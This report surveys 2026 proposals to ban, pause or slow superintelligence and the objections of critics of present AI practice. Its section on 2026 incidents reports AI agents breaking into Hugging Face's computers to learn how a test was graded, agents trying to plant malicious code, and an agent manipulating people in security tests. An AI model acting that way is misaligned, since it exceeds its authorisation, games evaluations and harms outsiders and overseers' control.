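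The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Unlike the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, this pause would end regardless of what scientists had learned by then.

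So the pause could end too early or too late. An administration could hire quickly, issue weak rules and let training resume even though nobody understood the systems any better. Or the department could write excellent rules, and the pause could still last for years because Congress would not fund the last few hundred employees. A president who disliked the law would prolong the pause by neglecting the department, and could end it sooner by quickly hiring people who wanted lax rules.

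After the pause, the bill would require companies to get permission to make stronger systems, and it would ban any system that exceeded people in most domains or could disempower them. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" AI might bring. He and Sanders therefore want to ban some AI permanently, pause other AI, and change how companies develop the rest. A person could consistently support any one of these measures and oppose the other two.

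At least one supporter of the bill seems to have had something less than a permanent ban in mind. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him. He expected the current path to end most likely in an "existential catastrophe", but he called the ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which could also describe a long pause.

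### What has happened to the bill

Neither version of the bill has become law. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, said that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda from its first day in charge.

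Sanders returned to the issue on 2 December, when he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and demanded both the pause and the ban (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). The phrase had no legal effect, because only the president can declare such an emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). In the same speech, Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He also spoke of jobs, privacy and children's emotional wellbeing. In March he had introduced a separate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

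Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses at the end of its two-year term, next on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce theirs, and may change the definition again. The Senate majority that Gioino writes Sanders will have behind him in January would be made up of his allies, who might not all vote for this bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a president's veto. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and the bill would introduce licensing after the pause. The bill has little chance of becoming law while he holds that view.

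Some people who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said people in the industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That objection applies to a halt by any single country.

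### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel's British bill has a test of whether a system could defeat the human authorities, but no test of ability. The table below shows whether each definition would cover three imaginary systems. It leaves out both bills' clauses on precursors.

| Definition | Equals people at most tasks; its operators can always stop it | Exceeds people at most tasks; its operators can always stop it | Poor at most tasks, but able to overthrow the national government |
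|---|---|---|---|
| US bill as announced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US bill as introduced | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders's post on X | No | No | No |
| Sobel's bill | No | No | Yes |

Suppose researchers found a reliable way to keep a very intelligent machine under control. The American bill would still ban the machine, because it would still exceed people in most domains, and developers would have to wait for Congress to repeal the law. Under Sobel's British bill, the same discovery might be enough to make the machine legal, because the bill's definition of superintelligence excludes a system that cannot get past the authorities. That definition may therefore work as a release condition, although the bill has no express one.

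That depends on how one reads the word "capability". A machine might have the skills to defeat the authorities and be held back only by its training or the locks on its data centre. If a court decided that such a machine still had the capability, the British ban would last as long as the American one.

The bill would bind only developers in the United Kingdom, who make up a small part of the industry but include Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. The government did not introduce the bill, and Parliament rarely passes such bills unless ministers make time for them.

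### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has argued for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone. In May 2026 it proposed a draft international agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections, but keep the right to civilian nuclear power. In the AI equivalent, states would give up superintelligence, let inspectors check this, and keep the benefits of other AI.

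MIRI's researchers published an earlier treaty proposal in November 2025. They wanted a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs, track AI chips so that each side could check on the other, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. The research ban goes further than either bill, because a scientist could break it without building a system. The halt would last only until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. That makes it a pause in this report's terms, although the researchers expect that condition to take a very long time to meet.

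The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful model partly because its history shows how the conditions for lifting a restriction can stop mattering. It entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A temporary halt on AI could become permanent in the same way if its members extended it at the end of its term, even if no one had shown that the danger remained.

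The comparison fails in at least two respects. The 1968 treaty let five states keep the nuclear weapons they already had, which other members have resented ever since. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so it should be easier for an AI agreement to treat all states alike. But the 1968 treaty also lets members leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the world has so far survived. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one such departure could kill everyone, so an AI agreement would need much stricter terms for leaving.

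### Slowing down without stopping

News reports often call any proposal to restrain AI a pause. Roll Call, for example, wrote in September of "industry and government calls for a pause", although the heads of the AI companies were mostly asking for a slower pace. A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose that developers working at full speed would reach superintelligence in two years:

- If they stopped for five years and then resumed at full speed, they would reach it in seven years, and for the first five nobody would build anything stronger than today's systems.
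- If they worked at a quarter of full speed, they would reach it in eight years, but they would build stronger systems in every one of those years.
- If they stopped until somebody had proved that superintelligence was safe, they would reach it two years after the proof, or never if there was no proof.

A slowdown can thus delay superintelligence for longer than a fixed pause, but it never requires development to stop until questions about safety are answered. People who ask for a slowdown accept that superintelligence will come on a certain schedule and hope that the safety work will be finished by then.

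The fullest plan of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that predicted disaster in its widely read 2025 essay *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* reports that the group's new essay proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, do not believe people can prevent superintelligence altogether. They want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would scale up "slowly and safely" instead of racing in secret. Thomas Larsen, another of the six, said developing superintelligence should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

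Like a treaty for a pause, the plan would require governments to verify what companies were doing. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, so that outsiders can check their work. But 2040 is a target date for superintelligence to arrive, not a condition for allowing it. If nobody knew how to control a superintelligence by 2039, a supporter of the October 2025 statement would want the prohibition to continue, while a supporter of the 2040 plan would have to decide whether to ask for more time.

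Several proposals from in and around the AI industry use the word "pace". An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate on how fast they progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. None of the three measures requires a company to stop training a model. An evaluator's findings might persuade a company to stop, but that decision would apply to only one model.

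By the end of November, Amodei wanted a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Phillips reports that Anthropic also announced it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve that model's successors. The six-week delay is a pause in the strict sense, but it is very short, applies only to Anthropic, and holds back one model without slowing later work.

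The 14-day wait works differently, because it applies again to every new model. If each generation of models takes six months to produce, two more weeks add only about 8 per cent. But people fear self-improving AI because its generations might come faster and faster. If AI could produce its own successor in a single day, the wait would stretch each cycle from one day to 15. However fast the AI became, the wait would limit it to about 26 generations a year (365 ÷ 14). The rule would therefore slow development most in the situation people fear most. Twenty-six generations a year could still be far too many, though, and the rule doesn't limit how much better each one may be than the last.

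OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day, and despite its milder language it comes closer to a halt. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that progress beyond "successive capability thresholds" should require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. A developer that couldn't do so at a given threshold would have to stop until it could. This halt differs from PauseAI's mainly in that it would start later and allow work to continue between thresholds. But Altman and Brockman also want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", so they expect companies to build superintelligence, which Sanders would ban. Their proposal can't be compared properly with his until somebody specifies where the thresholds are and who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

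### The talks between the United States and China

Nearly all these plans need the United States and China to agree. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. They introduced it during the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits to AI, including a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

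Trump had already told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The talks still led the United States to announce, on 25 September, a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue.

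Neither measure limits what anyone may build. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, for instance if one country's agents break into the other's computers and the second government has to decide whether that was an attack. It is closest to Khanna's request but doesn't provide for inspections. The two governments could eventually use the dialogue to negotiate a verified slowdown or a treaty like MIRI's, but the September announcement committed neither of them to a ban, a pause or a slower pace.

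## What critics of present practice object to and why

Critics of present practice object mainly to the use of other people's work, the treatment of data workers, automated decisions, synthetic media, and the power of a few large companies. They focus on people such as a novelist whose books a company copied to train a model, or a patient whose insurer used faulty software to refuse treatment. A treaty against superintelligence would not help either of them. The evidence is better for some of the critics' complaints than for others.

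### Work taken without consent

Companies copied millions of books, articles and pictures to train their models, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. They then sold programs that can compete with those people for work. The critics who replied to the 2023 pause letter called this theft.

The courts have been less sure. American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that fair use covered Anthropic's training of a model on books, but not its library of millions of books downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the writers who sued had brought too little evidence that its model harmed the market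 for their books. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Anthropic's payment therefore compensated authors for piracy, and a novelist who objects to the training itself got no ruling in her favour. She also has to answer the argument that people have always learned from books without asking the author. Her best answer is probably that no student reads millions of books to sell a service that writes new ones on demand.

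The critics want companies to ask permission to train on people's work, pay for it, and disclose what they used. Disclosure matters most at the start, because an author can't refuse or charge for a use she doesn't know about. Workers have also won terms by bargaining. In September 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America reached a contract with the Hollywood studios that limited how they could use AI but didn't ask any AI company to stop building it. A studio could not make a writer use AI, had to tell her if it gave her machine-generated material, and could not treat such material as a reason to reduce her credit. A writer could still use AI if the studio agreed. The two sides left training unresolved, and the guild reserved the right to argue that studios may not train models on its members' scripts.

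### The people who prepare the data

AI companies need people to label examples, rate a model's answers, and pick out violent or sexual text so that a filter can learn to recognise it. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading descriptions of child abuse, torture and murder. OpenAI used their labels to make ChatGPT less offensive. It paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for their work. The four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

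Sama gave a higher figure for take-home pay, up to $3.74 an hour, and said that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. The complaint is about injury as well as pay, so defending even the lower wages as ordinary for office work in Nairobi would answer only part of it. Office workers don't usually read about the torture of children for hours a day, and DAIR wrote of workers who developed post-traumatic stress disorder from filtering what generative systems produce. Time's report covers a single contractor, so it doesn't show how common such conditions are across the industry.

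The remedies are the same as for any dangerous job, such as higher pay, limits on exposure, and proper psychological care. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, also wants workers to have more say. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) calls worker organising the clearest path to protection from AI. The institute is thinking mostly of people whose employers introduce AI, and it complains that software for managing staff makes their work more routine and more closely watched.

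### Decisions made by software

Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces used software to judge people long before ChatGPT. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues explained how such software can discriminate even if nobody intends it to. American hospitals were using a program to choose which patients should get extra care. Its makers wanted it to find the sickest patients, but they trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18 to 47 per cent.

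That study compared the program's scores with patients' actual health. Critics often have much less evidence. Common Dreams' *How Greedy Corporations Are Weaponizing AI to 'Squeeze' Consumers* relays a report by two advocacy groups about nH Predict, a tool the insurer UnitedHealth used in deciding how much care patients needed. According to a lawsuit the groups cite, only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal against a denial, and about nine in ten of those win. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

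If the lawsuit's figures are right, then for every 10,000 claims UnitedHealth denies, 20 patients appeal and 18 win. If the other 9,980 denials are wrong at the same rate, UnitedHealth wrongly refuses care about 9,000 times. If only patients with very strong cases appeal, the number could be far lower, even as low as 18. We can't tell which from the appeals alone. Doctors would have to review a random sample of the denials.

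The figures do support a complaint about accountability, because the company has little reason to find out how often it is wrong if almost nobody appeals. AI Now makes the same point about such tools in general, which are often invisible to the people they are used to judge. It wants governments to ban the most harmful uses and to stop companies from "grading their own homework".

Some complaints of this type would remain even if the systems were accurate. Common Dreams also reports on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to work out how much each customer will pay. Car insurers, for example, adjust premiums according to how hard a driver brakes. The advocacy groups admit that this may reward some safe drivers, but they object that a company can charge a family more because it knows more about them, which a more accurate system would do better.

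### Synthetic media

Using AI to make a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent wrongs her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so a watermark identifying it as AI-generated does little to help her. It is better to ban making or sharing such pictures and to require websites to remove them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made publishing them a crime and gave websites 48 hours to remove one after a complaint.

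The other common complaint is that fakes mislead the public, above all before elections, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 2024 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, examined 78 election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. In *At a glance*, they list the study under the title "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem". In 2025 they wrote that many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections very soon, and that this had not happened. Seventy-eight known cases can't rule out successful fakes that nobody detected, and the tools have improved since. Still, the existence of fakes is not enough to show that synthetic media have already damaged democracy.

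### Concentrated power

AI Now objects mainly to the companies themselves. Its report *Artificial Power* argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

It attributes the concentration to how developers improve models. From about 2012, they found that existing methods gave much better results with more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already had the data centres and the money. New companies could build strong models only by renting those data centres or taking investment from their owners, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic did with Amazon, so the established companies profited even when a newcomer succeeded.

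The alleged wrong is less specific here than it is for the data workers. AI Now's underlying principle is that people should have some control over institutions that shape their work, prices and public services. This principle is widely held, but it is harder to agree on how to apply it, because somebody has to decide how much power is too much. The big companies were also powerful before generative AI, and AI Now itself says the pattern is not unique to this industry.

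AI Now wants competition law, labour organising and stricter regulation to reduce that power. It put some hope in American lawsuits against Google and Meta, but these have gone less well than it expected. A judge who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly refused in September 2025 to make it sell its browser, Chrome, and another judge ruled for Meta two months later. AI Now also called the industry a bubble with no profitable uses in sight. The companies' fast-growing revenue has made that forecast harder to defend, but the complaint about power does not depend on it, because success, if anything, makes the companies more powerful.

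AI Now does not call for a general halt to training, but it is not entirely clear how much AI would remain if its demands were met. It rejects "the current industry trajectory around large scale AI" and in places describes AI as inherently centralising, but elsewhere it imagines AI that supports fair wages and keeps workers safe.

### How this kind of criticism is justified

A critic of present practice with a good case can name someone who was harmed, say how, and appeal to a rule that most people already accept. Such rules include asking before taking someone's work, paying fairly for dangerous labour, treating equally sick hospital patients alike, and requiring whoever makes a decision to explain it and correct mistakes. The case doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will do in ten years, because the harm has already happened. The hospital program, for example, had passed over Black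 patients by 2019.

This gives the critics an advantage, because they can often settle a factual dispute by looking. They still have to show that the practice caused the harm. Insurers refused to pay for treatment long before they had AI, so a high rate of wrongful denials after a company adopts a new tool proves little by itself. A critic would want to compare it with the company's earlier rate, or with the rate at similar insurers without the tool. The hospital study is strong because the researchers could trace the unequal treatment to the choice to predict cost.

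Even a proven harm doesn't show that development should end. If a company underpays its data workers, the obvious remedy is to pay them more. A person who wants to stop the training of new models for the workers' sake has to explain why higher pay is impossible or not enough. A complaint may also apply to only part of the industry. The hospital program, for instance, was not a language model.

Some campaigners cite present harms as a reason to call for a halt, for example on new data centres. Most of the critics described here do not make that argument, and many oppose a general halt.

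### Why many critics reject a halt

Critics of present practice think the case for a halt exaggerates what AI can do. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction as sharing the mistaken belief that companies are close to building a mind. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR blamed that belief partly on *longtermism*, the view that our effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball says that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong and that working there makes them less reliable commentators.

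Critics also believe this exaggeration helps the companies. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. AI Now says companies use talk of artificial general intelligence to silence questions about their business, on the grounds that a product that will change everything can't wait for ordinary rules. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) says inflated claims cause direct harm by leading armies and hospitals to adopt systems that are not ready, and people who don't know the technology to trust its mistakes.

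A more modest objection doesn't assume that anyone is cynical. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply so quickly as forecasters look further ahead that nobody can plan around the forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, comes from risk assessment, where engineers have to justify their claims about how a system might fail. As Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports, she told WIRED in November 2026 that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She still fears that someone will put an unreliable model in charge of nuclear operations, which could fail disastrously with no superintelligence involved.

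These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. If nobody can forecast AI ten years ahead, nobody can be confident that it will be safe either. An advocate of a halt might accept Khlaaf's standards of evidence and say that companies should have to meet them before they train a stronger model. And even if talk of extinction helps the industry, the danger could still be real.

### AI as normal technology

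Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out the most complete alternative to the view that superintelligence is coming. By "normal" they mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species with a will of its own. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

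Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe four stages through which a technology passes before it changes society:

- Researchers give a model a new ability.
- A company turns that ability into a product.
- People learn to use the product.
- Organisations and laws change to make room for it.

Improving a technology doesn't speed up its adoption by much. Air traffic controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century equipment, although better equipment exists. In one survey, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024, while the models improved a great deal.

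Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, so governments have many chances to step in after a model exists and can worry less about how fast developers improve it. If they are right, a halt on training would target the wrong stage. They favour *resilience*, which means building institutions that can absorb unforeseen harms. They do not expect self-improving AI to change this, because much of an AI system's power depends on things outside it, such as permission, money and equipment that other people control.

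*AI as Normal Technology* admits that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is wrong.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are specific enough to check. They expected that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so this result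 doesn't quite refute the prediction, but it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor set the limit of AI's abilities too low.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The charge of distraction is separate from the charge of exaggeration, because people might worry about a real danger and still neglect a more urgent one. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, who used to direct a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

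Price's question is reasonable, but a critic can answer that time and money are limited even if concern is not. A legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on insurers. Whether talk of extinction really uses up such time is a causal question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophy paper, treats it as one and breaks the argument into premises. For example, one premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and another is that the hype distracts people from present harms.

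The paper questions both steps of the critics' argument. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction, the reverse of what the critics claim. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less attention to present harms, since companies worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract people. These are good reasons to doubt the argument, but they don't show that its conclusion is false.

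### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim by experiment. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online surveys with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

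Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants of each survey into four groups. Three of the groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI destroying humanity, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

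In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing harm. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked instead how likely a harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the existential headlines should have rated those harms lower.

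The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings. P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects were real, about three or four would still look significant by luck at the usual threshold of 0.05 (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted P corrects for this.

| Rating | Survey | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
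|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
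| Capability, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not lower their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, and in February it raised them slightly. In June, when participants rated every harm, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

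Only one result fits the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not replicate in the larger June survey. The June figures imply a standard error of about 0.15, so they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect could exist, but one as large as the May estimate looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

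Some readers have read too much into this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes herself made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

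The caution is justified, because the experiments measured how worried people were just after reading five headlines and can't show what years of such headlines would do. The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi used for their test also let participants give every danger the highest score, so they didn't have to choose between worries as ministers, editors and research funders do. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

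Critics often object to which dangers AI researchers work on. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told AI researchers that they were concentrating on the wrong ones. When someone objected that everybody already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, she answered that she rarely saw people discuss them, and kept hearing about mass unemployment and extinction instead. A survey of the public can't confirm or refute her complaint, because it is about what researchers work on. Counting grants, papers or parliamentary hearings over several years could test it, though it would still be hard to know what people would have worked on otherwise.

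### What the incidents of 2026 change

In the July incident that Sanders described when he announced his bill, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) mentions other cases, including one in which agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, an Anthropic agent manipulated people during security tests that the British government's AI institute had permitted.

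These events weaken the view that talk of dangerous AI is hype and that programs that string words together are too weak to do serious harm by themselves. Many security professionals reply that OpenAI had neglected basic precautions and that the agents did nothing new. They may be right about both, but it still takes considerable skill to find a weakness in a careless company's defences and then use it against another company.

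The incidents are poor evidence that AI has motives of its own. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as one of the unhelpful terms people use to talk about software as if it were human. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) says that the system had "gone rogue", but it means that no human knew of or approved what the agents did. Techdirt could accept that claim and still reject the word. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two long-standing sceptics of apocalyptic claims about technology, finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. AI could therefore be as dangerous as the campaigners say even if the critics are right that it has no will.

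The incidents also do not show that extinction is likely, though someone who already thought it was may reasonably be more worried now, because the agents did something their makers had not authorised. The agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's data centres, so the company could still switch them off. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

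The practice critics have a fairly strong case on responsibility. They have said since 2023 that the people who build a system should answer for what it does. AI Now Institute researcher Boyan Milanov told the New York Times in October that the companies were responsible for the failure to apply standard security measures, according to a summary in the institute's *Press Archives*. Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

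They have also become less confident about control. In 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control did not "even seem particularly hard". A year later they wrote that control was not a solved problem, and that people could control more capable agents only if they invested enough in it. The incident also counts against their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, because Hugging Face suffered a break-in while OpenAI was still running a test. They could answer that giving an agent tools it can use on the outside world is already a kind of deployment. But then regulating deployment would also mean regulating what happens inside the laboratories, well before a product goes on sale.

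Hugging Face is also an identifiable victim of something that has already happened. Loss of control used to appear only in the forecasts that critics of present practice distrusted, but they can now object to it on the same grounds as they object to a stolen book or a wrongly refused treatment.

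## Would the objection remain if the practice were put right?

If a company paid every author whose books it trains on, raised its data workers' wages and bought clean electricity, some of its critics would be satisfied, and others would still want it to stop developing AI. A reader can tell them apart with the *reform test*, which means asking whether an objection would remain if the practice it criticizes were put right.

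The test is harder to apply than it sounds. Critics rarely spell out what would have to change, and "this could be fixed" may mean that a company could do it next year, or only that no law of nature forbids it. It helps to go in steps:

1. Name the feature that the person objects to, and the kind of AI they have in mind. "AI is theft" might become "companies train language models on books without permission".
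2. Ask whether anyone could develop that kind of AI without the feature. If not, the feature is *unremovable*, and the objection is in-principle.
3. If someone could, ask whether anybody knows how, and whether the people able to do it have a motive or a law could realistically give them one. If both answers are yes, the feature is *removable now*. If either is no, it is *removable in theory*.

An objection is contingent if the feature it targets could be removed, even if only in theory. Whether an objection is contingent or in-principle doesn't settle whether it is sound, since someone can make an in-principle objection to a harm that doesn't exist or a contingent objection to one that is killing people.

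Philosophers have used similar distinctions for decades in disputes about weapons, crops and farm animals, and have found several ways these distinctions can go wrong.

### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) quotes two kinds of reason from the campaign's website. The first is that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". The second is that robots would understand too little of what was happening in battle to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Better engineering might answer the second objection but could not answer the first. Since one campaign can hold both, a reader has to apply the test to each reason separately.

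In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for in-principle objections to autonomous weapons. They thought most existing arguments against these weapons were contingent because they concerned faults that engineers might correct. Many of the arguments would also count against driverless cars, which few people want to ban.

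They first argued that no robot can exercise moral judgement, because a robot has to follow rules written by its programmers and moral judgement can't be reduced to written rules. However carefully someone drafts the rules, a case will eventually turn up in which following them is plainly wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions replied that programmers need not write the rules, since a machine can learn its own from a large set of examples. That reply looks stronger now than it did in 2015. Developers train language models in roughly this way, and the models answer moral questions at length, though whether they exercise judgement in doing so is still disputed.

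The three philosophers admitted that their premises might be false. They said the objection was non-contingent because its premises, if true, would be true of every future machine as well. They were right, but an in-principle objection need not be more certain than a contingent one. It is usually harder to establish, because it has to hold for machines that nobody has thought of yet.

Their other argument is that even a machine that chose its targets better than a soldier would not act for the right reasons, since it has no reasons of its own. The blog tests this by comparing a soldier of sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but does so only 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would strike 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Anyone who prefers the soldier must think that acting for the right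 reasons is worth 150 more attacks on wrong targets.

Purves and colleagues held that there is always a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but that a large enough advantage over human soldiers could outweigh it, so they did not call for an absolute ban. Simpson (2024) later replied, in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, that the argument is unsound.

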